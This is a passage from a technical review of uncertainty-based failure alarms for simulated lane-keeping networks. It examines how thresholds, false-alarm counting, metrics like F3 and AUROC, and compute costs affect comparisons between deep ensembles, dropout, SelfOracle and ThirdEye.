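Grewal and colleagues set the threshold from one nominal run per benchmark. In their separate overhead measurements, two nominal laps produced 11,031 images. If the simulator ran at the 10 to 12 frames a second that Stocco and Calzana report for it, a lap lasted eight or nine minutes and gave about 500 one-second windows.

A lap of 500 windows should contain about five false alarms at the 0.99 level, enough for a rough check. At 0.99999, the expected number is 0.005. The lap will almost certainly contain no false alarms, but that would very probably be true even if the actual rate were ten or twenty times higher. When 500 independent windows contain no false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/500, or one alarm every three minutes. Confirming a rate of one false alarm every 28 hours to the same standard would take about 300,000 windows without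 a false alarm, or 83 hours of driving. The 28-hour figure is therefore an extrapolation of the fitted curve, far beyond the highest score the lap is likely to contain.

Even 500 windows give less information than their number suggests, because neighbouring windows aren't independent. A bend that raises the score in one second usually raises it in the next. If neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, 500 windows give about as much information on the average score as 56 independent ones. The false alarms also come in bursts. At 0.99, a difficult bend might set off five alarms in a row, followed by eight minutes with none.

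Driving more laps of the same track reveals only a little more about false alarms on other sunny roads, because the car passes the same bends each time. An ensemble always gives the same image the same score, so if the first lap causes no false alarm, later ones probably won't either.

With SelfOracle's variational autoencoder, the version that later studies adopted, Stocco and Calzana expected false alarms in 5% of nominal windows and found 4.6%. When they expected 1%, they found 0.2%, a fifth as many. They take the nominal results as support for the Gamma fit, but only the 5% result is close to the expected rate. Averaging the scores probably explains part of the gap at 1%, since it removes isolated peaks. Close agreement at the 0.95 quantile therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement at 0.99, let alone at 0.99999.

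### Counting correct alarms and mistakes

Researchers grade alarms after the simulation, using recorded frames. The alarms don't stop the car or hand over control, so the grade measures whether an alarm came at the right time, not whether a fallback would have prevented the crash.

A true positive is a failure with an alarm in its detection window, and a false negative is a failure without one. A false positive is a safe window with an alarm, and a true negative is a safe window without one. TP, FN, FP and TN are the four counts.

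The detection window determines how early an alarm must come. Stocco and Calzana used a window of about three seconds, ending more than four seconds before the failure to leave time for a response. They also ignored at least five seconds after each failure, while the car got back on the road. The ThirdEye study and Grewal and colleagues used one-second windows, placed one, two or three seconds before the failure, and graded each position separately.

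Recall is the share of failures that the alarm predicts, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

R = TP / (TP + FN)

P = TP / (TP + FP)

Lowering the threshold can only keep recall the same or raise it, but it usually reduces precision. The F3 score combines the two and gives recall the greater weight:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R) = 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP)

One missed failure counts as much as nine false alarms in the denominator of the second form. Stocco and colleagues justify this weighting by saying that a missed failure is more serious than a false alarm.

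With this weighting, false alarms lower F3 very little. Grewal and colleagues report a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 1.00 for ensembles of five and ten networks in severe weather. This gives an F3 of 4.2/4.78, or about 0.88, even though 58 of every 100 alarms are false. The more common F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, would be 0.59.

An alarm that is always on can also get a good F3 score. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of graded windows that precede a failure. If that share is one half, F3 is 0.91. If it is one tenth, F3 is 0.53. So an F3 score of 0.90 could be very good or no better than that of an alarm that is always on, depending on that share.

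### When failures are rare

Experimenters choose that mix, and they need many failures. On the road, failures are rare, and the same alarm would have much lower precision. If π is the share of windows that precede a failure and f is the share of safe windows with a false alarm, then

P = Rπ / (Rπ + f(1 − π))

An alarm might have a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per safe window. In a test with 265 failures, the number in Grewal and colleagues' test set, and 1,500 safe windows, or about three laps, it would catch 252 failures and give 15 false alarms. Its precision would be 94% and its F3 score 0.95.

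If the same alarm runs in a car where one window in 10,000 precedes a failure, there are 100 failures in a million windows, or 278 hours of driving. The alarm catches 95 of them, but it also sounds in 1% of the 999,900 safe windows, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Precision is 95/10,094, or about 0.9%, and F3 falls to 0.09, even though the alarm's detection and false alarm rates are unchanged.

One failure every 2.8 hours is still a very high rate for a car. A better car would fail less often, so the precision would be even lower. For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about one in 10,000 with no loss of recall. That corresponds to a confidence level of 0.9999, which can't be verified with a single nominal lap either.

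For a tester the arithmetic is less discouraging, since mutants and heavy snow cause many failures per lap.

### Grades that need no threshold

Precision, recall and F3 all depend on the threshold, whereas AUROC is calculated from the scores without choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen window before a failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe window, with ties counting as one half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Grewal and colleagues used AUROC to choose which configurations to report in detail.

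Average precision also covers all thresholds. Starting from the highest score and moving down, it takes the precision each time recall increases and weights it by the size of the increase:

AP = Σ (R_k − R_{k−1}) · P_k

Suppose two pre-failure windows have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe windows have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The pre-failure window scores higher in five of the six pairs of one pre-failure and one safe window, so AUROC is 0.83. Precision is 1 at the threshold that catches only the first pre-failure window and 2/3 at the threshold that catches both, so average precision is also 0.83. If each safe window is replaced with ten identical ones, AUROC stays at 0.83, but catching both pre-failure windows now brings ten false alarms instead of one. Precision at that threshold falls to 2/12, and average precision falls to 0.58.

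This is why AUROC can look reassuring when failures are rare. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.92 in the runs with added weather and darkness, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same measure as average precision, was only 0.32. That is still far better than chance, which would give at most about 0.06, the share of failing windows in that test. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, though, only 28% of the alarms were correct.

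### Where the false alarms are counted

Precision also depends on which safe windows the experimenters include. These can come from nominal laps in sunshine or from the parts of a snowy run that the car drives without trouble.

Stocco and Calzana counted the two groups separately. At the 5% threshold, the variational autoencoder gave false alarms in 11.9% of safe windows in the changed conditions, compared with 4.6% in nominal laps. They calculated precision from the changed conditions, so an alarm during safe driving in snow reduced it. They counted only the first of several consecutive false alarms, reasoning that it would already have triggered the fallback.

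The later papers are less clear. Stocco and colleagues write that they measured false positives and true negatives in nominal simulations, but also that they measured precision in anomalous conditions, which they say is why it fell below the 95% they expected in nominal conditions. Grewal and colleagues repeat both statements almost word for word. In the slides for the ThirdEye talk, Stocco and colleagues illustrate the four counts with a "nominal window" beside the detection window, but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

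The explanation confuses specificity with precision, which is part of the problem. The 95% is the share of nominal windows that should stay below the threshold, which is specificity, or one minus the false-alarm rate. A nominal lap contains no failures, so every alarm in it is false and precision is zero.

The published results suggest that the false positives came from nominal laps. About 66% of ThirdEye's 349 failures occurred in 20 mutant laps and the rest in 51 laps with changed weather or light, which gives about 11.5 failures per mutant lap and 2.3 per weather lap. One of the two best versions caught nearly all of them, and its precision averaged 69% for mutants, 34% in milder weather and 30% in severe weather. These figures imply between four and six false positives per lap on each benchmark. The number should be nearly constant like this if each test run was compared with a nominal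 lap. If the false positives had come from the test runs themselves, heavy snow should have produced more of them than a mutant driving in sunshine. The calculation is rough because it treats averages over many runs as if they described a typical lap, but it agrees with the plain statement in both papers. Most likely, true positives come from the test runs and false positives from nominal laps, and precision combines the two.

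On that reading, an alarm in a snowy scene that the car handles safely counts as neither a true positive, because no failure follows, nor a false positive, because the lap isn't nominal.

A detector that only recognises bad weather could then get a perfect grade. If ten foggy laps of 500 windows each contain 20 failures in all, an alarm that sounds constantly in fog and never in sunshine catches all 20 and has no false positives in the nominal lap, so precision, recall and F3 are all 1. If the 4,980 safe foggy windows also counted as false positives, precision would be 0.4% and F3 about 0.04. Such an alarm detects fog, which a rain or light sensor might do more cheaply, but doesn't distinguish the dangerous moments from the rest.

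Mutants offer some protection because a weather detector would miss their failures, but the same gap remains because Grewal and colleagues recorded the nominal laps with the unmutated network. A score that was always higher for a badly trained network would predict every mutant failure and cause no false alarms in those laps, even if it stayed just as high while the mutant drove well.

One argument for leaving safe driving in snow out of the count is that a network trained only in sunshine may get through a snowstorm by luck, and a tester may want a warning about the whole storm. Counting every alarm there as false can also penalize early warnings. Under SelfOracle's rules, an alarm ten seconds before a crash falls in a normal window and counts as a false alarm, although on the road it might be the most useful warning.

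An alarm that stopped a car on the road in every harmless drizzle would make the system unusable, and precision measured on sunny laps can't rule this out. Reporting the false-alarm rate for safe driving in changed conditions, alongside the rate for nominal conditions, would at least expose the problem.

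## Controlled experiments on lane keeping

At the 2024 software-testing conference ICST, Grewal and colleagues presented the main test of model uncertainty as a failure alarm for lane keeping. They compared Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and two older alarms, SelfOracle and ThirdEye, on the same 265 failures. The ensembles performed best on average, by a clear margin. The importance of that margin depends on how the team set the thresholds, where they counted false alarms and which networks produced the uncertainty scores.

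### The two older alarms

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested SelfOracle, the alarm based on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the camera image, on the steering networks DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. Each network drove two laps of three tracks in sunshine and in seven conditions involving darkness, rain, snow or fog, which made 72 simulations. At the 0.95 confidence level, SelfOracle with a variational autoencoder predicted 405 of 526 failures (77%) with a precision of 28%. At 0.99, it predicted 56% of failures with a precision of 32%.

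An autoencoder with a single hidden layer predicted 72% of the failures at the 0.95 level, but a convolutional autoencoder predicted only 4%. Perhaps the convolutional one reconstructed unfamiliar scenes almost as well as familiar ones, so its reconstruction error rose too little to trigger an alarm.

SelfOracle's predictions got only slightly worse when its developers asked for warnings up to about six seconds before a failure. They advised caution about this result because their simulator kept changing the intensity of the weather. The images therefore contained something abnormal most of the time, and the alarm may have responded to the weather rather than to the coming failure.

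ThirdEye, unlike SelfOracle, uses the steering network. For each frame, it computes an attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the steering command. If f is the network and x the image, the map is the derivative

h(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂x

Stocco and colleagues averaged this map over 20 copies of the image with random noise added, because the derivative of a single image fluctuates sharply. In their example of normal driving, the bright parts of the map follow the edges of the lane. A few seconds before a failure, much of the brightness has moved to the background. They tried three scores: the map's average brightness, its average change from one frame to the next, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. The change between frames became the standard version. It is based on the idea that constant shifts in the network's attention indicate uncertainty.

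On 349 failures, this version's F3 of 85% came from an average precision of 44% and a recall of 99%. SelfOracle's F3 of 57% on the same failures is probably wrong. In severe weather, its printed precision of 23% and recall of 87% should give an F3 of about 68%, but the printed F3 is 33%. The mean and maximum versions of SelfOracle also have identical F3 values there (33, 32 and 33 for the three warning times) despite different precision and recall, which looks like a copying error. Recalculating F3 from the printed precision and recall raises SelfOracle's average to about 69%, which reduces ThirdEye's lead from 28 points to 16.

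### The 2024 experiment

Grewal and colleagues reused the ThirdEye study's 71 one-lap simulations, which fall into three groups:

- **Severe weather** has 21 laps with darkness, rain, snow or fog, alone or combined. Most of these laps also have a large change in the light.
- **Moderate weather** has 30 laps with rain, snow or fog under the normal bright sky, each at ten intensities from 10% to 100%.
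- **Mutants** has 20 sunny laps driven by faulty versions of DAVE-2. A tool called DeepCrime created the faults by imitating real engineering mistakes, such as wrong labels in the training data or a poor learning rate. Stocco and colleagues discarded mutants that failed constantly from the start.

The 2024 paper counts 265 failures in these groups, 84 fewer than the ThirdEye study, and gives no reason for the difference.

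SelfOracle and ThirdEye could use the DAVE-2 networks from the earlier studies, but the uncertainty methods needed new networks. Grewal and colleagues trained these on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving in both directions around the track, plus examples of the car recovering its position. For dropout, they added a dropout layer between all the layers, then combined seven dropout rates with nine settings for the number of passes. For ensembles, they trained 138 networks and grouped them into 30 ensembles of up to 120 members. They kept only networks that could drive several sunny laps without a failure.

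The three best dropout configurations all used a rate of 5%, with 32, 64 and 128 passes. Since 5% was the lowest rate in the search, a lower one might have done better.

### Results by type of failure

The table gives precision, recall and F3 in per cent, averaged over detection windows one, two and three seconds before the failure. The confidence level of each threshold is in brackets.

| Alarm | Severe weather | Moderate weather | Mutants | All three |
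|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes (0.99) | 22 / 96 / 71 | 26 / 83 / 67 | 63 / 95 / 90 | 37 / 92 / 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 (0.999) | 42 / 100 / 87 | 91 / 89 / 89 | 100 / 92 / 93 | 78 / 94 / 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 (0.999) | 42 / 100 / 87 | 96 / 92 / 93 | 100 / 95 / 95 | 79 / 96 / 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 (0.999) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 / 90 | 98 / 93 / 93 | 96 / 94 / 94 |
| SelfOracle (0.99) | 72 / 95 / 92 | 44 / 84 / 76 | 65 / 57 / 57 | 60 / 79 / 75 |
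| ThirdEye (0.95) | 19 / 94 / 66 | 12 / 75 / 47 | 43 / 95 / 84 | 24 / 88 / 66 |

Dropout did about as well as SelfOracle overall, catching more failures but giving more false alarms. Grewal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in F3 between the two. Using more than 32 passes didn't help, as average F3 was 73% with 64 passes and 74% with 128. One would expect this if 32 passes already measure the spread well enough and the remaining errors come from what the spread represents.

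The ensembles' clearest advantage over SelfOracle is on the mutants. SelfOracle missed 43% of the mutants' failures, while the five-member ensemble missed 8%. SelfOracle's autoencoder detects only unusual images, so it can miss a faulty driving model on an ordinary sunny road.

### Results by warning time

All the alarms did worse when they had to warn earlier. The next table gives the average F3 over the three groups.

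| Alarm | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 96 | 93 | 80 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96 | 94 | 85 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 99 | 84 |
| SelfOracle | 89 | 75 | 61 |
| ThirdEye | 69 | 66 | 62 |

The last column matters most for avoiding a crash, because three seconds of warning was sufficient in earlier work with this simulator. In moderate weather, the ensembles of 5 and 50 both caught every failure one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead.

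The five-member ensemble's precision in moderate weather also fell, from 100% at warning times of one and two seconds to 72% at three. The paper averages its results over conditions, so the drop could come from a few runs in which the alarm caught no failures and therefore had a precision of zero. False alarms probably didn't increase, because the false positives probably came from nominal laps, where their number can't depend on the warning time.

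In severe weather, all three ensembles caught 100% of failures at one, two and three seconds ahead. An alarm that sounded throughout bad weather would also catch the same share at each interval, so the ensembles may only have reacted to darkness and snow, much as SelfOracle's developers suspected of their own tool. In the other two groups, recall was lower further ahead of the failure. For the five-member ensemble, it fell from 100% to 70% in moderate weather and from 100% to 81% for mutants. The score in those runs must often have crossed the threshold only in the last few seconds, so it did respond to something about the approaching failure. This makes the fall in recall better evidence for the uncertainty hypothesis than the perfect results in severe weather.

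### The claim of no false alarms

According to the abstract, deep ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with a relatively small number of networks. This held for the mutants, where the ensembles of 5 and 10 networks had a precision of 100%. In severe weather, though, 58% of their alarms were false. SelfOracle did better there, with a precision of 72% and an F3 of 92%, compared with 42% and 87% for the two ensembles.

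Only the fifty-member ensemble had no false alarms in severe weather. It also had the best F3, 94%, but may be impractical according to the paper's discussion section. The introduction instead attributes that score to a relatively constrained configuration that can run in real time.

The 42% precision is based on very little driving. Since every failure was caught, it means about 1.4 false alarms per failure. Each group has one nominal lap, driven in sunny weather, and the weather laps in the ThirdEye study averaged about 2.3 failures each. If the severe-weather laps were typical, the ensembles gave roughly three false alarms in the nominal lap. At the 0.999 level, a lap of about 500 one-second windows should give half a false alarm on average, so three is more than expected, but a single difficult bend could have caused all of them. SelfOracle's lead in severe weather is therefore no more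 certain than the fifty-member ensemble's perfect score.

The false-alarm counts are probably too low for all the methods. Grewal and colleagues included three nominal laps in the evaluation set to estimate the thresholds, and the paper describes no other nominal laps, so they apparently counted false alarms on the same three. A threshold usually suits the laps it was fitted to better than new ones. A separate sunny lap would have given a fairer count.

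### Whose uncertainty predicted the failures?

Grewal and colleagues seem to have measured the uncertainty of networks that were not driving the car, although they present the score as the driving network's own uncertainty. The failures come from existing simulations in which the older DAVE-2 networks and the mutants drove the car. The new dropout networks and ensembles seem only to have scored the recorded images. The paper reports 15.7 million scores for 380,717 images, or about 41 per image. If each configuration had driven the car itself, it would have produced its own images and failures.

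This may not matter much in bad weather. The old and new networks had the same basic design and were trained on similar sunny images, so they probably perform poorly on many of the same scenes.

It matters more for the mutants. Every network in the ensembles had driven several sunny laps without a failure, so their disagreement can't reveal a mutant's bad labels or poor learning rate. It can only reflect what the camera records once the fault affects the driving, such as an unusual view from near the edge of the road.

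The recall figures support this reading. ThirdEye, which in the original study took its attention maps from the mutants themselves, caught 99% of their failures one second ahead and 91% three seconds ahead. The five-member ensemble's recall fell from 100% to 81% over the same range. An alarm that responds to the car's drift has less to detect three seconds before a failure, whereas a faulty network's internal state may look unusual for the whole lap.

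The mutant results are therefore evidence for a separate monitor, a group of well-trained networks that process images of the road while another network drives. Such a monitor could be useful, especially to engineers who test many versions of a driving network. But the experiment doesn't establish that a network's uncertainty predicts its own failures. It also doesn't cover an ensemble that steers by the average of its members' commands, which might drive better than any single member and fail in different places.

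### Choices that affect the ranking

Grewal and colleagues set each method's confidence level to the one that gave it the best F3 on the evaluation failures. ThirdEye's level was 0.95 and the ensembles' was 0.999, which allowed ThirdEye fifty times as many false alarms in nominal driving. This difference explains part of the gap between ThirdEye's average precision of 24% and the fifty-member ensemble's 96%. The team also used the same failures to pick the best ensembles and dropout settings from dozens of candidates, while each older alarm had one configuration. The usual remedy is to choose settings on one set of runs and report results on another.

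These choices probably inflated the ensembles' scores without creating their lead. The ensembles did well at all five confidence levels, so their scores didn't depend on choosing a favorable threshold, whereas dropout's F3 fell at levels above 0.99.

The older alarms' results also changed a lot between the two papers, although both used the same simulations. ThirdEye's average F3 fell from 85% in 2022 to 66% in 2024, while SelfOracle's rose to 75% from 57%, or from about 69% after the correction above. The 2024 study changed the window length to match the actual frame rate and raised SelfOracle's threshold from 0.95 to 0.99. Together with the lower count of failures, these changes turned ThirdEye's corrected lead of 16 points into a 9-point lead for SelfOracle.

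That 25-point swing is larger than the 15 to 19 points by which the ensembles beat SelfOracle. Grewal and colleagues report that the ensembles' lead over both older alarms is statistically significant. But a significance test estimates how easily chance could produce a difference, not how a different window length would have affected the lead.

### Stronger detectors of unfamiliar images

SelfOracle may also be a weak baseline. It belongs to the reconstruction-based family of detectors. Distance-based detectors turn the image into a list of numbers, its features, and measure how far these are from the features of the training images. Density-based detectors estimate how probable the features are given the training data. A fourth family uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates artificial images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

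In tests of nine widely used detectors from these four families on simulated and real driving images, distance-based detectors gave the best and most consistent results, followed closely by density-based ones. The tests covered three weather effects and four adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to mislead a network). Reconstruction-based detectors were less stable, particularly under the attacks. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models* (2025), estimating the density of features from four large pretrained vision networks also worked well, detecting unfamiliar scenes better than seven specialised methods on nine synthetic and real datasets.

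But methods that measure distance don't always predict failures well. SelfOracle's developers compared it with their own version of DeepRoad, an earlier distance-based method. DeepRoad reduced each image to three numbers and averaged the distances to the 500 nearest of 3,000 training images. At the 0.95 level, it predicted only 33% of the failures, while SelfOracle predicted 77%. Using only three numbers per image may have removed most of the useful detail. Modern features keep far more of it.

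The newer comparisons also test a different task, which is to recognise altered images whether or not a car would crash there. A detector that recognises snow better could still give a false alarm on every snowy road that the car handles well. Still, the ensembles' advantage in bad weather might shrink or disappear against a good distance-based detector. The mutants would be a harder test for such a detector, because their images become unusual only once the car has begun to drift.

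### One track in one simulator

Grewal and colleagues trained their new networks on just over 32,000 images, which matches the 32,243 that SelfOracle's developers recorded on the simulator's lakeside track. The networks therefore probably learned to drive on that track alone, and may have learned its bends and scenery as well as how to keep to a lane. A low uncertainty score on a sunny lap could then mean that the track is familiar from training, and the score might rise on any unfamiliar road, even one where the car drives well.

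The 265 failures are also less varied than they might appear, because they come from 71 laps. A car that leaves the road at the same bend in fog of 70%, 80% and 90% intensity adds three failures to the count, but these are not independent evidence. One difficult bend could therefore dominate the results for a whole group.

The same steering network might fail differently in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) ran DAVE-2 and other driving networks in three simulators, Udacity, BeamNG and Donkey. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane on road segments shorter than 15 metres that led into a left turn, then stayed there and failed. It kept to its lane on such segments in Udacity and Donkey, and the paper suggests that differences in how the simulators draw the scene may explain some of this behaviour. A classifier could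 often predict where the simulators would disagree, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89, so the disagreements weren't purely random. An alarm that performs well in Udacity may therefore be predicting failures that are partly caused by the simulator.

No other team appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison in a second simulator. Engineers have trained deep ensembles in CARLA to forecast how far a car will stray from its lane, which is a different task from predicting these failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems* looks at cases where uncertainty and failure don't coincide, such as a network that is uncertain but steers correctly.

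Grewal and colleagues have published their code and data, which should make a replication easier. However, *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024) tried to reproduce the results of several related methods for judging whether a network is reliable in use, and found this hard even with the original software and data. Running the methods on anything else was harder still.

With deliberate faults and artificial weather, the experimenter knows what changed. If the score rises in fog but stays low in sunshine on the same track, the fog or its effect on the driving must be responsible. But the experimenter also decides how common each problem is. Two thirds of the failures in the ThirdEye study came from mutants, and that proportion reflects the choice of faults rather than the problems of any real fleet. The simulations contain no failures caused by another driver, a pedestrian or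 a misleading road marking, so an average over the three groups can't predict how many such failures an alarm would catch.

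## What the estimators cost in time and memory

An ensemble of five networks requires training, storing and running all five. Dropout with 32 passes needs only one network but has to run it 32 times for every frame. Either method could produce its score too late to be useful, depending on the size of the network and the hardware.

### Passes, frames and memory

One forward pass, the calculation that turns an image into an output, takes time t. Run in sequence, M ensemble members take M·t per frame and T dropout passes take T·t. Run in parallel on hardware with enough idle capacity, either method can take little more than t, though the total arithmetic stays the same. An ensemble stores M sets of weights and dropout stores one, but parallel passes also need working memory for their intermediate results.

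The estimators differ more sharply in training compute. An ensemble of M networks needs M complete training runs, while dropout needs only one, regardless of the number of forward passes used for prediction. But *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) states that dropout often needs more passes than methods that take more compute to train.

A camera at 30 frames a second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds (ms). If one pass takes 5 ms, five passes in sequence take 25 ms and finish before the next image arrives, but 32 passes take 160 ms, so the score arrives almost five frames after its image.

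Such a delay would be serious for steering, so an ensemble that steers by the mean of its members has to finish before the next frame arrives. A separate alarm can take longer. With one-second windows, it could score every fifth frame and still have six scores per window, though it might miss a short spike between scored frames. The computing time also shortens the warning, but losing 160 ms out of three seconds is tolerable.

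### The lane-keeping measurements

Grewal and colleagues timed their alarms on the 11,031 images from two sunny laps. Their desktop computer had a graphics processor (GPU), but they used only the main processor, an eight-core AMD Ryzen 7 3800XT, with all 16 threads enabled. The ensemble members ran concurrently, and so did the dropout passes.

| Method | Time per image | Time divided by number of passes |
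|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms | 0.50 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms | 0.35 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 ms | 0.43 ms |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 ms | 0.37 ms |

Among the uncertainty estimators, only the one using 128 forward passes takes more than 33 ms. SelfOracle takes 12.8 ms. The paper describes ThirdEye as 105 times slower than deep ensembles but does not specify the ensemble size. ThirdEye would take about 260 ms if the comparison is with the five-member ensemble, or about 1.9 seconds if it is with the fifty-member one. Computing ThirdEye's attention maps takes much more work than a forward pass.

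The small ensemble was faster than dropout mainly because it needed five passes instead of 32. Grewal and colleagues attribute its speed to running several networks at once, but the dropout passes also ran in parallel. A straight line through each method's two measurements gives almost the same added time per pass, 0.34 ms for an ensemble member and 0.35 ms for a dropout pass. By the same rough estimate, five dropout passes would take about 4 ms.

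The team's best dropout configurations all used 32 or more passes, probably because of sampling noise. With only a few passes, such as five, the score fluctuates randomly, and the alarm picks out the highest fluctuation in each window. An ensemble's score doesn't have this noise.

Memory was not an obstacle for either method. Dropout used 635 MB and the ensemble of 50 used 1.37 GB. One network takes up about 4.7 MB, so software and working data must account for nearly all of the 635 MB. Each of the other 49 networks in the ensemble added about 15 MB, so an ensemble of five would use roughly 700 MB.

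ThirdEye used 7.3 GB of memory and SelfOracle used 27.6 GB. SelfOracle's memory use was probably due more to the test program than to the method. All 11,031 images would take up only 1.7 GB as 32-bit numbers at the 80 × 160 pixels the steering networks used, and a working alarm needs to hold only the current image.

Testers can score recordings overnight, so the total time matters more to them than the delay for each image. At the measured speeds, five networks would score all 380,717 images in the evaluation set in 16 minutes. Dropout with 128 passes would take five hours, and ThirdEye would take 28 hours by the lower estimate. The whole experiment took 11.5 days of computing.

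An average of 2.5 ms on a desktop isn't enough to judge whether an estimator is fast enough for a car, because the slowest frames matter too and other programs compete for the processor. *SlackDrive* (2026), which describes a method for fitting a planner's computation to the time available, lists details that a timing report should include, including the GPU and its power mode, the software versions, the batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together), the numerical precision and the competing workload.

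### Larger planners

End-to-end planners are far bigger than DAVE-2. The planner in *RCT-AD* (2026) has 99.6 million parameters, about 400 times as many as DAVE-2, and takes 138.6 ms to produce one plan. *FactorDrive* (2026) reports an average of 3.46 seconds over 400 samples for a planner that generates a chain of reasoning before its path. TransFuser++, which combines camera images with laser scans and drives in CARLA, is faster. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) measured it at 33.3 frames a second in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

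| Planner | NVIDIA GPU | One plan | Distance covered meanwhile at 30 mph | Five plans in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | RTX 4090 | 30 ms | 0.4 m | 0.15 s |
| *RCT-AD* | RTX A6000 | 139 ms | 1.9 m | 0.69 s |
| *FactorDrive* | H100 | 3.46 s | 46 m | 17 s |

The timings come from different GPUs, so the table can't be used to rank the planners, but none of them can complete two full passes within 33 ms. The reasoning planner takes more than three seconds to produce a single plan, which is longer than the warning time the lane-keeping study aimed for.

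Five copies of the 139 ms planner would still be faster than 32 full dropout passes, which would take 4.4 seconds. But each extra copy would need substantial computing resources, whereas an extra DAVE-2 network needs very little. The weights of five copies would fill about 2 GB at 32-bit precision, which a workstation GPU can hold. Computation is the harder problem, since each pass takes 379 billion operations and copies on one GPU would have to share its processing units. Running all five in parallel at full speed could take five GPUs.

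Training is also a constraint. Wintel and colleagues used two A100 GPUs to train their own planner, first training the perception layers for 31 passes over the data and then the whole system for another 61. The full dataset has about 555,000 samples. A conventional five-member ensemble would require running all of this training five times. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had enough compute to build ensembles for only two of their four planners, and they retrained only the later modules of those two.

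*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses uncertainty to weight a planner's open-loop errors, then measures how well the weighted errors correlate with closed-loop driving scores. Replacing dropout with a more resource-intensive ensemble raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.80, but the paper describes dropout as more efficient for larger models.

### Repeating only the last layers

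Most of a planner's computation goes into turning camera images into features. If dropout is active only in the layers after that, the expensive part has to run once per frame:

time per frame = t_shared + T · t_head

Xiong and colleagues did this with UniAD, using dropout in one small component of its planning head. Ten passes over 6,019 recorded samples took 19 minutes on four GH200 GPUs, or about 0.19 seconds per sample using all four. That time includes one ordinary pass of the full planner per sample. They don't report the two times separately, so the time added by the ten passes is unknown.

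The five members of the UniAD ensemble share the trained modules for vision, tracking and mapping, and differ only in the modules that forecast motion and plan the path. A car could therefore run the shared modules once, then run each member's forecasting and planning modules separately.

The drawback is that the shared part adds no variation between passes. If it fails to detect a bus, every pass starts from the same features, with the bus missing. The outputs might still differ because the features are unusual, but this isn't guaranteed.

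Wintel and colleagues get their spread of paths from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path over a few steps, so different noise gives a different path. Their planner, EnDfuser, runs TransFuser++'s perception layers once per frame and then generates many paths in parallel. On an RTX 4090 it ran at 29.8 frames a second with one path and 29.0 with 128, so the 127 extra paths added less than 1 ms per frame. The diffusion steps have to run in sequence, and increasing them from 2 to 16 cut the rate to 15.1 frames a second.

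Unlike an ensemble's predictions, EnDfuser's 128 paths all come from the same weights, so their spread reflects the range of plausible driving the model learned. This is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread need not grow on an unfamiliar road.

### Ensembles that share weights

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, keep one full weight matrix W per layer and give each member i two short vectors, r_i and s_i. The member's weights are

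W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries and each member adds only 2,000. The members' weights never have to exist as separate matrices, because scaling the layer's inputs by r_i and its outputs by s_i has the same effect.

Wen and colleagues report that, with four members, the method runs three times as fast as an ordinary ensemble and uses a third of the memory. The memory saving holds on any hardware, but the speedup depends on the machine. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains that the method repeats the input once per member and processes the copies together. This is fast on a GPU with idle capacity, but the large matrix multiplication still happens once for every member, so a planner that already uses its GPU's full capacity would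 gain little time.

Packed-Ensembles reduce the arithmetic itself. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, divide the channels of one network into M separate groups, each of which acts as a small network of its own. If α is the factor by which they widen the whole network and γ is the number of further subdivisions within each member, a layer needs

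α² / (M · γ)

times as many weights as in the original. With M = 4, α = 2 and γ = 1, four members cost as much as one ordinary network, and each is half as wide. With α = M and γ = 1 they are full-size, and the saving disappears.

Laurent and colleagues compared four-member versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on small photographs. They set γ to 2 for the packed version. They also tested Masksembles, a method similar to dropout that switches off units in a few fixed patterns. AUROC here measures how well the network's confidence separates familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers.

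| Method | Weights (millions) | Operations (billions) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 23.5 | 1.30 | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| BatchEnsemble | 23.6 | 5.19 | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Masksembles | 23.8 | 5.19 | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 14.6 | 1.00 | 95.9% | 95.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.1 | 5.19 | 96.0% | 94.7% |

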